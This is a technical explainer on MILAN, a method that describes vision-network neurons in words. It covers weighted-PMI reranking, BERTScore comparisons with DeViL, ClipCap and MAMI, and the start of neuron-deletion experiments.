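Wang and colleagues chose λ for each captioner by trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. With an LSTM as the language model, as in MILAN, the best values were 0.1 or 0.2, and the benefits were modest. For one captioner, reranking with an LSTM and λ = 0.2 lowered a measure of how often captions mention absent objects from 8.68 to 8.20. It also raised SPICE-U, which Wang and colleagues designed to reward captions for naming things that few images contain, from 23.70 to 24.46. However, reranking with an LSTM slightly lowered all four standard measures of similarity to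 human captions for all three captioners tested. Mixing the LSTM with a simple model of word frequencies gave better overall results.

### Weighted PMI in MILAN

Hernandez and colleagues also found that choosing descriptions by pure PMI tends to produce disfluent text. They explain that the p(d) term discourages common function words such as "the". This is easier to see if PMI is written as a sum over the words w of the description:

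PMI(d; E) = Σ [ log p(w | earlier words, E) − log p(w | earlier words) ]

The word "the" is about as predictable without the pictures as with them, so it adds almost nothing to the sum, while a word closely tied to the pictures can add a lot. A search for the highest sum therefore favours strings full of unusual content words, whether or not they form a phrase.

PMI also cannot exceed −log p(d), because p(d|E) cannot exceed 1. A description that people use for 8% of neurons can therefore score at most about 2.5, even if everyone would use it for the neuron in question. For gibberish, p(d) is tiny, so the limit is very high. Neither network saw such strings in training, so both estimate their probabilities unreliably. With unlimited possible strings, some will get a high PMI only because the captioner overestimated their probability.

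MILAN therefore uses the weighted PMI from image captioning, with λ = 0.2:

weighted PMI = log p(d|E) − λ log p(d)

Adding and subtracting λ log p(d|E) turns this into

weighted PMI = (1 − λ) log p(d|E) + λ PMI(d; E)

so with λ = 0.2 the captioner's log-probability has a weight of 0.8 and PMI a weight of 0.2. Despite the "mutual information" in MILAN's name, the captioner's own preference counts for much more.

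The logarithms are natural, so they are measured in nats, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. If a specific description is one nat less probable than a generic one for a given neuron, it must be more than five nats rarer across all neurons to score higher, because 0.2 × 5 = 1. Five nats is a factor of about 148.

"Yellow taxis" was one-fifth as probable as "yellow objects", so to meet this condition it must be more than 5⁵ = 3,125 times rarer in general. If people would write "yellow objects" for one neuron in 500, MILAN would prefer "yellow taxis" only if people would write it for fewer than one neuron in about 1.5 million. MILAN would therefore probably still output "yellow objects". Under pure PMI, fewer than one in 2,500 would be enough for "yellow taxis" to be preferred.

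A low λ helps keep the wording natural. Suppose that for every hundred people who write "dog faces", one writes "canine faces", whatever the pictures show. Then both p(d|E) and p(d) are 100 times lower for "canine faces", so their ratio is unchanged and pure PMI scores the two phrases equally. With λ = 0.2, "canine faces" scores 0.8 × log 100, or about 3.7 nats, lower than "dog faces". Even a low λ doesn't completely remove the reward for unusual words. In one example from Wang and colleagues, reranking changed a "group" of giraffes into a "herd", which raised SPICE-U without making the caption much more informative.

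Hernandez and colleagues also limit which descriptions the score can choose from. MILAN describes a neuron in four steps:

1. It runs beam search with the captioner. At every step, the search extends each partial description by one word in every possible way, and keeps the 50 most probable results.
2. When the search ends, it takes the 50 descriptions in the beam as candidates.
3. It uses the prior to calculate log p(d) for each candidate.
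4. It calculates the weighted PMI of each candidate and outputs the description with the highest score.

The first two steps don't use the prior, so rarity can help a gibberish description only if it is already among the captioner's 50 most probable descriptions.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A neuron's exemplar set shows dogs' faces, and MILAN chooses between "animals", "dog faces" and the garbled string "dog dog snout of". The last three columns give the weighted PMI for different values of λ, with the highest score for each value in bold.

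| Description | Captioner's log-probability | Prior's log-probability | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animals" | −2.0 | −2.5 | **−2.0** | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| "dog faces" | −2.6 | −6.5 | −2.6 | **−1.3** | 3.9 |
| "dog dog snout of" | −9.0 | −18.0 | −9.0 | −5.4 | **9.0** |

For "dog faces" at λ = 0.2, for example, the score is −2.6 − 0.2 × (−6.5) = −2.6 + 1.3 = −1.3.

With λ = 0, "animals" scores highest because the captioner assigns it the highest probability. With λ = 1, the garbled string scores highest by a wide margin because the captioner assigns it a probability of only about 0.0001, but the prior assigns it one thousands of times lower. "Dog faces" scores highest for any λ between 0.15 and about 0.56, so the exact value doesn't matter much in this case.

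The beam search would probably have removed the garbled string anyway. If it finds 50 descriptions with probabilities above 0.0001, the string never becomes a candidate, and even ranking by pure PMI would put "dog faces" first.

Weighted PMI does not always favour the more specific description. If the exemplar set showed dogs, cats and horses, the captioner might give "dog faces" a log-probability of −5.0 instead of −2.6. At λ = 0.2, "dog faces" would then score −5.0 + 1.3 = −3.7, and "animals" would score higher if its log-probability stayed at −2.0.

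### Comparison with plain captioning and the older methods

Hernandez and colleagues tested whether reranking helps on the four image classifiers among their seed models. For each classifier, they trained MILAN on the annotations of all the other networks, used it to describe the classifier's neurons, and compared the results with the human descriptions using BERTScore. They repeated this with the captioner alone, choosing descriptions by p(d|E), and with the two older labelling methods.

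| Held-out network | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | Captioner alone | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

MILAN scored highest on every network, beating Network Dissection by about 0.12 on average. The captioner alone accounts for about 0.075 of this lead, and reranking accounts for the remaining 0.05 or so. Some of the captioner's lead over Network Dissection must come from style, since only the captioner learned to write like the annotators. Comparing MILAN with the captioner alone is fairer because both use the annotators' style.

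Reranking raised the score by 0.04 to 0.08 on three networks, but by only 0.01 on the Places365 version of ResNet152. Each test covered more than a thousand neurons, so the larger gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The 0.01 gain could easily be due to chance or to slight differences in phrasing. Hernandez and colleagues did not publish results for other values of λ, so it's unclear whether a stronger or weaker penalty would have done better.

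Reranking brought descriptions closer to human ones, which is a little surprising because Wang and colleagues found a slight move in the opposite direction with the same kind of prior. One likely reason is that people disagree much more about neurons than about ordinary photographs. This spreads the probability over many specific descriptions, which makes the captioner's most probable description especially bland. The studies also measured similarity differently, so this explanation is only a guess.

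Compositional Explanations scored far below Network Dissection, partly because its formulas were complicated and its vocabulary was smaller. Its concepts came from one labelled dataset, while Network Dissection drew its labels from several segmentation models.

The settings were not ideal for either method. Hernandez and colleagues removed textures from Network Dissection's vocabulary, although annotators often described patterns such as stripes. For Compositional Explanations, they searched for formulas of up to three concepts with no penalty for length, so the search could add a concept even if it barely improved the fit. The comparison shows that MILAN's descriptions resemble human ones more closely, but it probably exaggerates the gap in how well the methods identify what activates a neuron.

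Later work suggests that a captioner can match human descriptions as well without PMI. *DeViL* (Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to translate image features into a prompt for an existing language model, which writes the description by choosing the most probable word at each step. After training on MILANNOTATIONS, DeViL got an average BERTScore of 0.382 over 13 tests, compared with 0.362 for MILAN. DeViL differs from MILAN in much more than the decoding rule, so this result doesn't show that MILAN would do as well without reranking.

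PMI is supposed to improve how well a description distinguishes a neuron from others, but none of these scores measures that directly. Laina and colleagues had tested this for clusters of images by asking people to read a description and pick the image that belonged to the cluster. A similar test on neurons, with and without reranking, would have been better evidence for MILAN's decoding rule than a comparison of wording.

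### What reranking cannot fix

Reranking can't recover a description that is missing from the beam. MILAN described one BigGAN neuron as "Similar color patterns", while a person described it as "sea life". Hernandez and colleagues present this as an example of a concept missing from the training data. In that case, the captioner would give "sea life" a very low probability, and if the phrase was not among the 50 candidates, MILAN could not have selected it at any value of λ. MIT News also reported that some of MILAN's descriptions were still too vague.

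The variety of the candidates matters more than their number. When Li and colleagues reduced their beam from 200 to 20 on Twitter conversations, the BLEU score for reranking fell only from 5.90 to 5.76, because even the shorter lists were varied enough. *Belief Revision based Caption Re-ranker with Visual Semantic Information* (2022) reports that reranking image captions works less well when the beam contains repeated or similar captions. Neuron descriptions are so short that many of MILAN's 50 candidates could be near-duplicates, such as "dog face", "dog faces" and "the faces of dogs". *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) describes several ways to diversify a chatbot's candidates, but MILAN uses ordinary beam search.

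The prior can also raise the score of a wrong description, because a rare phrase gets the same bonus whether or not it is true of the neuron. One AlexNet neuron responded to what a person called "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects", but MILAN described it as "Noodle dishes". Hernandez and colleagues class this as a failure to generalise to unfamiliar concepts, and the captioner alone might have made the same mistake. But "Noodle dishes" is surely a rare description, so its weighted score would have been higher than that of a safer candidate such as "food" if the captioner gave the two about the same probability.

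Another weakness is that the prior measures how common a description is among MILANNOTATIONS' annotators, not among the neurons of the network that MILAN is describing. Recent work on vision-language models suggests a way around this. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Decoding*, study why such models mention things that aren't in the picture. They use the same ratio of probabilities to separate the influence of the image from that of the language prior, although their method for correcting the models works differently. They also show that the prior can be estimated by averaging the model's own predictions over many images. For MILAN, this would mean

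p(d) ≈ (1/n) Σ p(d|Eⱼ), summing over the exemplar sets Eⱼ of the network's n neurons

In the earlier example of a network trained only on birds, "bird heads" would then lose its advantage. The captioner and the prior would also be consistent with each other, so the description with the highest PMI would be the one from which the captioner's exemplar set is easiest to guess. But this would take much more computation. For a layer of 2,048 neurons, the captioner would have to score each neuron's 50 candidates on all 2,048 exemplar sets, or about 100,000 pairs per neuron, whereas MILAN's language model scores each candidate once. Later methods kept weighted PMI but computed it with CLIP instead of a captioner trained on annotations.

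Finally, the rule favours short descriptions. The score is a sum over words, and an additional word w raises it only if

p(w | earlier words, E) > p(w | earlier words)^0.2

leaving aside the change in the probability of ending the description there. Suppose the prior gives a word a probability of 0.001. The right-hand side is then about 0.25, so the captioner must give the word a probability above 25% for it to be worth adding. With pure PMI, anything above 0.1% would be enough. The low λ that keeps MILAN's descriptions fluent therefore also tends to keep them short. Li and colleagues found it important to add a bonus for each word to their score, but MILAN's score has no such bonus.

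This may partly explain why MILAN's descriptions are so much shorter than people's, and why MILAN left the cupcakes out of its description of the neuron for dog faces and cupcakes. Mentioning them would also have required the word "and", which the pictures make only slightly more likely.

Fauzulhaq, Parwitayasa and colleagues (2024), in *MAMI*, report that MILAN does poorly on neurons with long human descriptions. They retrained it on the Places365 part of MILANNOTATIONS and compared it with a version that combines three ways of weighting the exemplar images. For a neuron whose annotator had listed mountains, a double bed, a brick building, the Eiffel Tower and several other things, MILAN produced "Towers" and the combined version produced "Towers and mountains". It is hard to say which description is best, because the annotator listed what was in the pictures, as the instructions allowed,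 while "Towers" may come closer to what some of them have in common. Another of MILAN's descriptions, "Roofs and roofs", is plainly a failure, since "and roofs" adds no information.

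## Agreement with human descriptions on unseen models, 2022–2024

MILAN is useful only if it can describe neurons that nobody has annotated, including neurons in models absent from its training data. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by splitting MILANNOTATIONS in 13 ways. For each split, they trained MILAN on one part, used it to describe neurons in the other, and compared its descriptions with the human annotations using BERTScore.

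They call these tests a "sanity check" of the trained models inside MILAN, not direct evidence of its reliability as a tool. They consider the final test to be whether people can act on the descriptions.

### The 13 tests

The table also gives the number of different words that MILAN used in each test and the average length of its descriptions.

| What changes | Training neurons | Test neurons | Number tested | Different words | Average length | BERTScore |
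|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons only | 90% of AlexNet, ImageNet | The other 10% | 115 | 100 | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Neurons only | 90% of AlexNet, Places365 | The other 10% | 137 | 46 | 2.5 | 0.47 |
| Neurons only | 90% of ResNet152, ImageNet | The other 10% | 390 | 121 | 2.8 | 0.35 |
| Neurons only | 90% of ResNet152, Places365 | The other 10% | 390 | 376 | 4.3 | 0.28 |
| Neurons only | 90% of BigGAN, ImageNet | The other 10% | 374 | 112 | 2.2 | 0.49 |
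| Neurons only | 90% of BigGAN, Places365 | The other 10% | 499 | 245 | 3.8 | 0.52 |
| Architecture | AlexNet | ResNet152 | 7,808 | 326 | 3.0 | 0.28 |
| Architecture | ResNet152 | AlexNet | 2,528 | 275 | 2.7 | 0.35 |
| Architecture | All convolutional networks | DINO | 1,200 | 200 | 2.6 | 0.34 |
| Dataset | ImageNet models | Places365 models | 10,272 | 271 | 2.2 | 0.30 |
| Dataset | Places365 models | ImageNet models | 8,800 | 309 | 3.1 | 0.33 |
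| Task | Classifiers | BigGAN | 8,736 | 202 | 2.1 | 0.34 |
| Task | BigGAN | Classifiers | 10,336 | 336 | 3.2 | 0.27 |

The six within-network tests are the easiest, with an average score of 0.42. Each uses a captioner trained on a single network. For the ImageNet version of AlexNet, that left only about 1,040 neurons for training. Training on so little data was unstable, so Hernandez and colleagues stopped only after ten passes without improvement, instead of the usual four. The test neurons are new to the captioner, but they come from the same layers as the training neurons, their pictures come from the same source, and the training data may well include similar neurons.

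The other seven tests use networks that contributed no neurons to the training data, and their average score is 0.32. The tests between AlexNet and ResNet152 change little besides the architecture, since both are convolutional image classifiers with ImageNet and Places365 versions.

DINO differs from the other networks in more ways, since it is a transformer and learned without labels. MILAN scored 0.34 on it, almost the same as the 0.35 it got on AlexNet after training on ResNet152. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that MILAN labels transformer neurons correctly as often as convolutional ones. The scores support only the narrower conclusion that its descriptions of both were about equally similar to human descriptions. The pictures were also familiar, because DINO and three of the networks in the training data all learned from ImageNet.

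The dataset tests use different pictures for training and testing, but the same architectures. The ImageNet test leaves out DINO, as its neuron count shows. MILAN's encoder is an ImageNet classifier, so even a captioner trained only on Places365 neurons describes ImageNet pictures using features learned from ImageNet. The task tests compare classifiers, which take photographs as input, with BigGAN, which generates imitation photographs.

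All 13 tests use only seven models and two collections of everyday photographs. Workers on the same platform described neurons in every network under the same instructions, so part of MILAN's score may come from learning how they write. The tests provide no evidence about medical scans or satellite images, and little about how well MILAN would match people who describe neurons in a different style.

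In *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduces a competing method, Oikarinen and Weng compared a version of MILAN trained on neurons from both datasets with one trained only on Places365 neurons. They found that MILAN's descriptions were sometimes very accurate but often too generic or wrong. They judged the examples themselves, so this is weak evidence of how often MILAN fails.

### Some networks are easier to describe than others

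MILAN scores higher when transferring from classifiers to BigGAN (0.34) than from BigGAN to classifiers (0.27), which Hernandez and colleagues call the hardest case. The difference may not reflect transfer alone, because a score also depends on how predictably people described the test network. In the six within-network tests, MILAN's scores correlate with agreement between annotators at about 0.83, and the Places365 version of ResNet152 is lowest on both.

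One way to allow for this is to compare each transfer score with MILAN's scores on the same networks after training on them. The middle column below shows the average of those within-network scores, weighted by the number of neurons in each network. DINO is missing because it had no within-network test.

| Transfer | Trained on the same networks | Trained on other networks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
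| AlexNet to ResNet152 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| ResNet152 to AlexNet | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| ImageNet to Places365 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Places365 to ImageNet | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Classifiers to BigGAN | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| BigGAN to classifiers | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

By this measure, transfer to BigGAN loses the most, and transfer from BigGAN to classifiers loses less than half as much. The comparison between AlexNet and ResNet152 is also reversed. ResNet152 gets low scores whatever the training data, probably because people disagree about its neurons.

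The large drop for BigGAN may have more to do with the wording of its annotations than with its neurons. Fauzulhaq and colleagues list "items", "merchandise" and "store" among the ten most common words in the annotations of BigGAN's Places365 version. A captioner trained on this network can learn such stock words, while one trained on classifiers is less likely to. The annotations are also repetitive. Workers used 1,062 different words for the 2,048 neurons in this network's first block, compared with 1,970 for the same number of neurons in the last block of ResNet152's Places365 version, although the ResNet152 descriptions were also about a quarter longer. This repetition probably explains a good deal of MILAN's highest score, 0.52.

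MILAN's vocabulary became very small in the transfer tests. After training on classifiers, it described 8,736 BigGAN neurons with only 202 different words, averaging 2.1 words per description. Workers used 1,147 different words for a single block of BigGAN's ImageNet version. Many neurons must therefore have received the same or nearly the same description from MILAN. BERTScore doesn't penalise this repetition, because it compares each description only with the human descriptions of the same neuron.

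### What MILAN gets wrong

Hernandez and colleagues published three failures that illustrate different kinds of error. MILAN described an AlexNet neuron as "noodle dishes" when its exemplars included brass instruments. The phrase is fluent and specific, so a reader could not tell from the wording that it is wrong. MILAN also described the brass instruments in another neuron's exemplars as flutes, which is a closer match.

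MILAN generated the description "Similar color patterns" for the BigGAN neuron that a worker described as "sea life". This may be true of the pictures, but it's too vague to be useful. Someone searching a network's descriptions for animals would miss this neuron.

MILAN labelled a DINO neuron "Athletes", but the highlighted regions showed the crowd. The label fit the scene but not the highlighted part, probably because MILAN's encoder also takes in the area around the highlighted region.

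These errors have different consequences for a user, but an average BERTScore doesn't separate them. Hernandez and colleagues also printed 18 randomly chosen descriptions from the tests, which give a fairer impression than hand-picked examples. Several are close to the human version:

| Person | MILAN |
|---|---|
| "hands of a person" | "Human hands" |
| "noses" | "Dog noses" |
| "areas that look like keys on a keyboard" | "Number pads" |
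| "green animals and plants" | "Grass" |
| "horizontal lines" | "Diagonal lines" |
| "sign or monument, keyboard" | "Sewer cover, text on a sign, text on a sign, text on" |

"Dog noses" is more specific than the human description and could be an improvement or an error, depending on whether the neuron also responds to other noses. "Grass" leaves out the animals. "Diagonal lines" contradicts the human description, but a text similarity measure would probably score the two phrases as similar because they share a noun and both adjectives describe direction. The last description repeats itself until it reaches the captioner's 15-step limit, if commas count as steps. Reranking with PMI evidently doesn't remove all disfluent text.

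### Why MILAN agrees with people more than they agree with each other

MILAN's scores are higher than the agreement between its annotators. For the Places365 version of BigGAN, annotator agreement was 0.24, while MILAN scored 0.52 on held-out neurons. The same is true of all six networks with a within-network test, and of DINO, where annotator agreement was 0.23 and MILAN scored 0.34. These scores can't show that MILAN describes neurons better than people do, because human descriptions are the standard of comparison.

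Part of the gap may come from how the scores were combined. Each neuron has three human descriptions, and Hernandez and colleagues do not say how they turned three comparisons into one score. When a text has several references, the standard BERTScore software compares it with the closest one, according to the release notes in PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*. If Hernandez and colleagues used this feature, MILAN got the best of three scores for each neuron. The agreement between annotators could be an average over pairs, or at most the best of two scores, since each annotator's description can be compared with only two others.

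The best of three scores can be much higher than a typical one. If the three scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the best is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. With an assumed mean of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.15, it would be

0.22 + 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.35

That would be enough to explain the gap for DINO and for the Places365 version of ResNet152, and nearly enough for its ImageNet version. Explaining the gap for the Places365 version of BigGAN would require a standard deviation of about 0.33, which seems too large, so something else probably contributes.

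A second explanation doesn't depend on the software. A typical description can be closer to each of three people's descriptions than these are to one another. Suppose that each description is a vector made up of a part of length s that all three share and a part of length n that is peculiar to one person, with all these parts at right angles. The cosine similarity between two people's descriptions is then

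r = s² / (s² + n²)

and the similarity between the shared part alone and one person's description is

s / √(s² + n²) = √r

If people agree at 0.25, a description containing only what they share agrees with each of them at 0.5. BERTScore compares texts token by token, so this example illustrates the effect but doesn't estimate MILAN's score. The effect is probably real, though, because a captioner trained on thousands of descriptions tends to produce typical wording and leave out individual quirks.

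Annotators' descriptions can overlap for reasons unrelated to the neuron. Three workers might all recognise food, or they might only share a habit of writing "objects". Bai and colleagues found that the word "depictions" was highly similar to the annotations, which shows that a description can score well by matching how annotators tend to write.

Bai and colleagues also provide a partial check on the puzzle. They used a version of MILAN trained on Places365 neurons to describe the 103 neurons they had selected from a ResNet152 trained on ImageNet. Its descriptions had a raw BERTScore of 0.8472 against the human annotations, and the annotations scored 0.8482 against one another. MILAN scored slightly higher than people in three of the four blocks and lower in the last. This suggests that MILAN is about level with people rather than far above them, as one would expect if much of the original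 gap came from using the closest reference. But Bai and colleagues favored neurons with similar annotations, which raises the agreement between people, so the check is not conclusive.

### DeViL and ClipCap

Dani and colleagues later ran the same 13 tests with two captioners that rely on pretrained language models. ClipCap, an existing image captioning model, translates CLIP's vector for an image into a short series of vectors. A language model then uses these as the start of a text and continues it with a caption. DeViL works similarly but draws on several layers of the image encoder, much as MILAN does. Training changes only DeViL's translation network, not the encoder or the language model.

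Dani and colleagues designed DeViL to describe single images. To apply it to neurons, they pooled the features of the 15 masked images, whereas MILAN's decoder reweights the images before generating each word. Because DeViL keeps only the most probable word at each step, it has no list of candidate descriptions to rerank with PMI.

DeViL was tested with two encoders: CLIP's version of ResNet50, which was also used for ClipCap, and the ResNet101 that MILAN uses.

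| Test | MILAN | ClipCap | DeViL, ResNet101 | DeViL, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 13 tests | 0.362 | 0.381 | 0.384 | 0.382 |
| Within AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Within AlexNet, Places365 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Within ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Within ResNet152, Places365 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Within BigGAN, ImageNet | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
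| Within BigGAN, Places365 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| AlexNet to ResNet152 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| ResNet152 to AlexNet | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Convolutional networks to DINO | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| ImageNet to Places365 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Places365 to ImageNet | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Classifiers to BigGAN | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| BigGAN to classifiers | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

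With MILAN's own encoder, DeViL scores higher than MILAN in ten tests, ties in two and scores lower in one. The margins are mostly 0.01 to 0.04, but DeViL leads by 0.09 in the within-network test on ResNet152's Places365 version, which accounts for about a third of its average lead. ClipCap beats MILAN in eight tests, ties in three and loses in two.

Small tests count heavily in the means. The six within-network tests make up nearly half of each mean but contain only 1,905 of the 51,585 neuron descriptions that MILAN produced. Their results may also not be quite comparable, since later researchers may have tested on different neurons. Fauzulhaq and colleagues note that the original split into training and test neurons was not disclosed. The seven transfer tests avoid this problem because they divide the data by network. On these tests, the newer captioners still lead MILAN, but by less than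 0.02. The mean is 0.316 for MILAN, 0.333 for ClipCap, and 0.333 and 0.331 for the two versions of DeViL.

DeViL did no better with CLIP than with ResNet101, although CLIP's training on a huge number of captioned images might be expected to make its features easier to put into words than those of an ImageNet classifier. DeViL's advantage over MILAN must therefore come mainly from its translation network, its pretrained language model or the way it chooses words. Since DeViL merges the 15 images into one input, MILAN's ability to focus on different images for different words seems to matter little for these scores. That ability should matter most for neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but averaging over all neurons would largely hide the effect.

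Dani and colleagues also show that captioners with the same BERTScore can differ a lot on other measures.

| Measure | ClipCap | DeViL, CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.381 | 0.382 |
| BLEU | 3.99 | 6.28 |
| METEOR | 9.62 | 11.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 27.0 | 30.6 |
| CIDEr | 25.1 | 33.7 |
| SPICE | 10.8 | 13.3 |

BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L and CIDEr all depend on matching words or phrases, and CIDEr gives rare ones more weight. SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations that two captions mention. DeViL clearly outscores ClipCap on all five. It apparently reproduces the annotators' words more often, while ClipCap scores nearly as well on BERTScore, which also counts related words. There are no such figures for MILAN, so it's unclear whether its gap to DeViL would also be larger on these measures than on BERTScore.

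Some of DeViL's descriptions are better than their scores indicate. It described exemplars of a stadium crowd, on which MILAN had failed, as "people and stadiums". For another neuron, the annotators and MILAN mentioned only hands, while DeViL wrote "hands and arms". Dani and colleagues point out that arms are also visible in the masked images. If so, DeViL's description is more complete, but the extra word can only lower its precision against annotations that omit arms.

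### MAMI

Fauzulhaq and colleagues took a different approach with MAMI. They kept MILAN's LSTM decoder and its mutual-information rule, and changed only how the decoder weighs its input. MAMI combines MILAN's attention, which adds transformed versions of the image vector and the decoder's hidden state, with two other mechanisms. Luong attention multiplies the two vectors instead of adding them:

s(j) = h · W v(j)

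Here h is the hidden state, v(j) is the vector for image j and W is a learned matrix. Self-attention weighs the items in a set by their similarity to one another. MAMI adds the results of all three.

The aim was to handle long descriptions better. Workers wrote up to 47 words about a single ResNet152 neuron, although the average for that network is about five. Fauzulhaq and colleagues used only the Places365 networks because downloading ImageNet would have taken too much time and storage. They made their own data split, and changed the batch size and learning rate to suit their hardware. They retrained MILAN under the same conditions to keep the comparison fair. The table shows BERTScores, and its last row combines the data from all three networks.

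| Places365 network | MILAN, published | MILAN, retrained | Luong only | Self-attention only | MAMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.470 | 0.403 | 0.437 | 0.410 | 0.415 |
| ResNet152 | 0.280 | 0.311 | 0.352 | 0.361 | 0.350 |
| BigGAN | 0.520 | 0.531 | 0.546 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| All three | – | 0.473 | 0.478 | 0.471 | 0.481 |

MAMI scores higher than the retrained MILAN in every row, but on each individual network one of the simpler mechanisms beats MAMI. On the combined data, MAMI scores highest, 0.008 above the retrained MILAN, and its BLEU score is 17.7, compared with 14.6 for the retrained MILAN.

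The two MILAN columns show the same method, but a new split and new training settings lowered its score on AlexNet by 0.067 and raised it on ResNet152 by 0.031. Both changes are larger than DeViL's average lead over MILAN. Some of the AlexNet drop may be due to chance, because the published score came from only 137 neurons. When two groups train and test captioners separately, a difference of a few hundredths on a single network is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

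The results for ResNet152 also don't quite support the claim that MAMI handles long descriptions better. A better method for long descriptions should raise recall, which measures how much of the human description the model's description covers, but MAMI's recall was 0.291, down from 0.318 for the retrained MILAN. Its precision was higher, at 0.443 compared with 0.331, meaning that more of the content in its descriptions matched the annotations. On the combined data, both precision and recall rose by about 0.01 or less.

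Long annotations can be poor targets. In one example from Fauzulhaq and colleagues, the human annotation is a rambling sentence about colourful images that "tell different appealing stories" and have shapes at their centre. MILAN described the same neuron as "Pink colored objects" and MAMI as "Fluorescent pink and purple objects". Both are clearer than the human description, so their similarity to it is weak evidence of which is better.

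### How much small differences in BERTScore mean

The mean BERTScores of ClipCap and both versions of DeViL are within 0.003 of one another, although the models use different encoders and translation networks. One possible reason is that differences among the human descriptions limit how high a model can score. If three people describe a neuron differently, no single short phrase can match them all, so even an ideal description would score well below 1. Researchers could estimate this limit by scoring each worker's description against the other two in the same way they score a model's, but it is unclear whether the published agreement figures were calculated this way.

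Bai and colleagues compared MILAN with CLIP-Dissect and their own method, Describe-and-Dissect, on the 103 ResNet152 neurons. They used three measures of similarity to the annotations, and the ranking of the methods changed completely from one measure to another.

| Similarity measure | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP cosine similarity | 0.770 | 0.739 | 0.777 |
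| MPNet cosine similarity | 0.139 | 0.197 | 0.109 |
| BERTScore (not rescaled) | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.849 |

Describe-and-Dissect ranks first on two measures and last on the third, the reverse is true of CLIP-Dissect, and MILAN is always in the middle. CLIP-Dissect chooses from a list of concepts and usually produces a single word, which may raise its MPNet score. "Depictions", also a single word, scored very well on that measure. Because the rankings change so much between measures, it would be unwise to choose a method based on only one of them.

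Dani and colleagues argue that small margins in BERTScore can still indicate a reliable ranking. Zhang and colleagues provide some support for this, as they found that BERTScore agreed well with human judgements of translation and image captioning systems, and better than SPICE did for captions. But image captions are full sentences about one picture, while neuron descriptions are often two or three words long. In such a short phrase, one wrong word can change the meaning completely while half of the phrase still matches exactly, as with "horizontal lines" and "diagonal lines".

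BERTScore has an option that would make it more sensitive to specific content. It can weight each token w by its inverse document frequency,

idf(w) = −log (share of reference texts that contain w)

so that rare words count for more. If "objects" appeared in 10% of human descriptions and "cupcakes" in 0.1%, their weights would be 2.3 and 6.9, and missing the cupcakes would cost three times as much as missing the objects. This would suit MILAN's aim of favouring specific descriptions, but Hernandez and colleagues do not mention using it. With unweighted scores, a method that improves only the rare, informative words gets little credit.

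This makes it hard to judge from these results whether a captioner needs PMI. Hernandez and colleagues found that reranking raised MILAN's score on all four classifiers they tested, but DeViL and ClipCap outscored MILAN without using reranking. Both findings could be right, because a small decoder trained from scratch on noisy annotations may be especially prone to vague phrases, which reranking corrects, while a pretrained language model may need less correction. Alternatively, DeViL's descriptions may be as vague as an LSTM's would be without reranking, but phrased more like the annotators'. Reranking DeViL's candidates with PMI, and measuring how well people can use the descriptions to tell neurons apart, would help to decide between these explanations. MAMI's results don't help, because Fauzulhaq and colleagues used the mutual-information rule throughout.

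MILAN and the annotators see the same 15 images, so they could make the same mistake and still get a perfect agreement score. For example, if both wrote "text" for the AlexNet neuron that responds to text on screens, their descriptions would match exactly but be too broad. Detecting this requires showing the neuron other text and measuring its activation, as later evaluations do in various ways.

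## What MILAN has been used for: analysis, auditing and editing

In three experiments, Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN's descriptions to select neurons, then deleted those neurons or inspected them more closely. Deletion can test a description against the network's behavior, which BERTScore does not measure.

### Deleting neurons by the wording of their descriptions

In the first experiment, Hernandez and colleagues studied which kinds of neurons matter most to an image classifier. They trained MILAN on all the convolutional neurons in MILANNOTATIONS and used it to describe 1,024 neurons in ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet152, trained on ImageNet. They took these neurons from the first convolutional layer and the outputs of the four residual blocks, leaving out the layers inside the blocks.

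They then gave each neuron seven scores based only on the wording of its description. Four were counts of nouns, verbs, prepositions and adjectives. Two measured the description's length and the depth of its parse tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure. The last was the maximum word difference:

D = max ‖u(a) − u(b)‖, over all pairs of words a and b in the description

Here u(a) is a vector representing the meaning of word a. Words with unrelated meanings have vectors that are far apart, so D should be high for a description like "dog faces and cupcakes". MIT News gives "vases and fossils" as another example.

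For each score, they deleted neurons from highest-scoring to lowest, 2% (about 20 neurons) at a time, and measured accuracy on ImageNet's validation images after every step. For comparison, they deleted neurons in five random orders.

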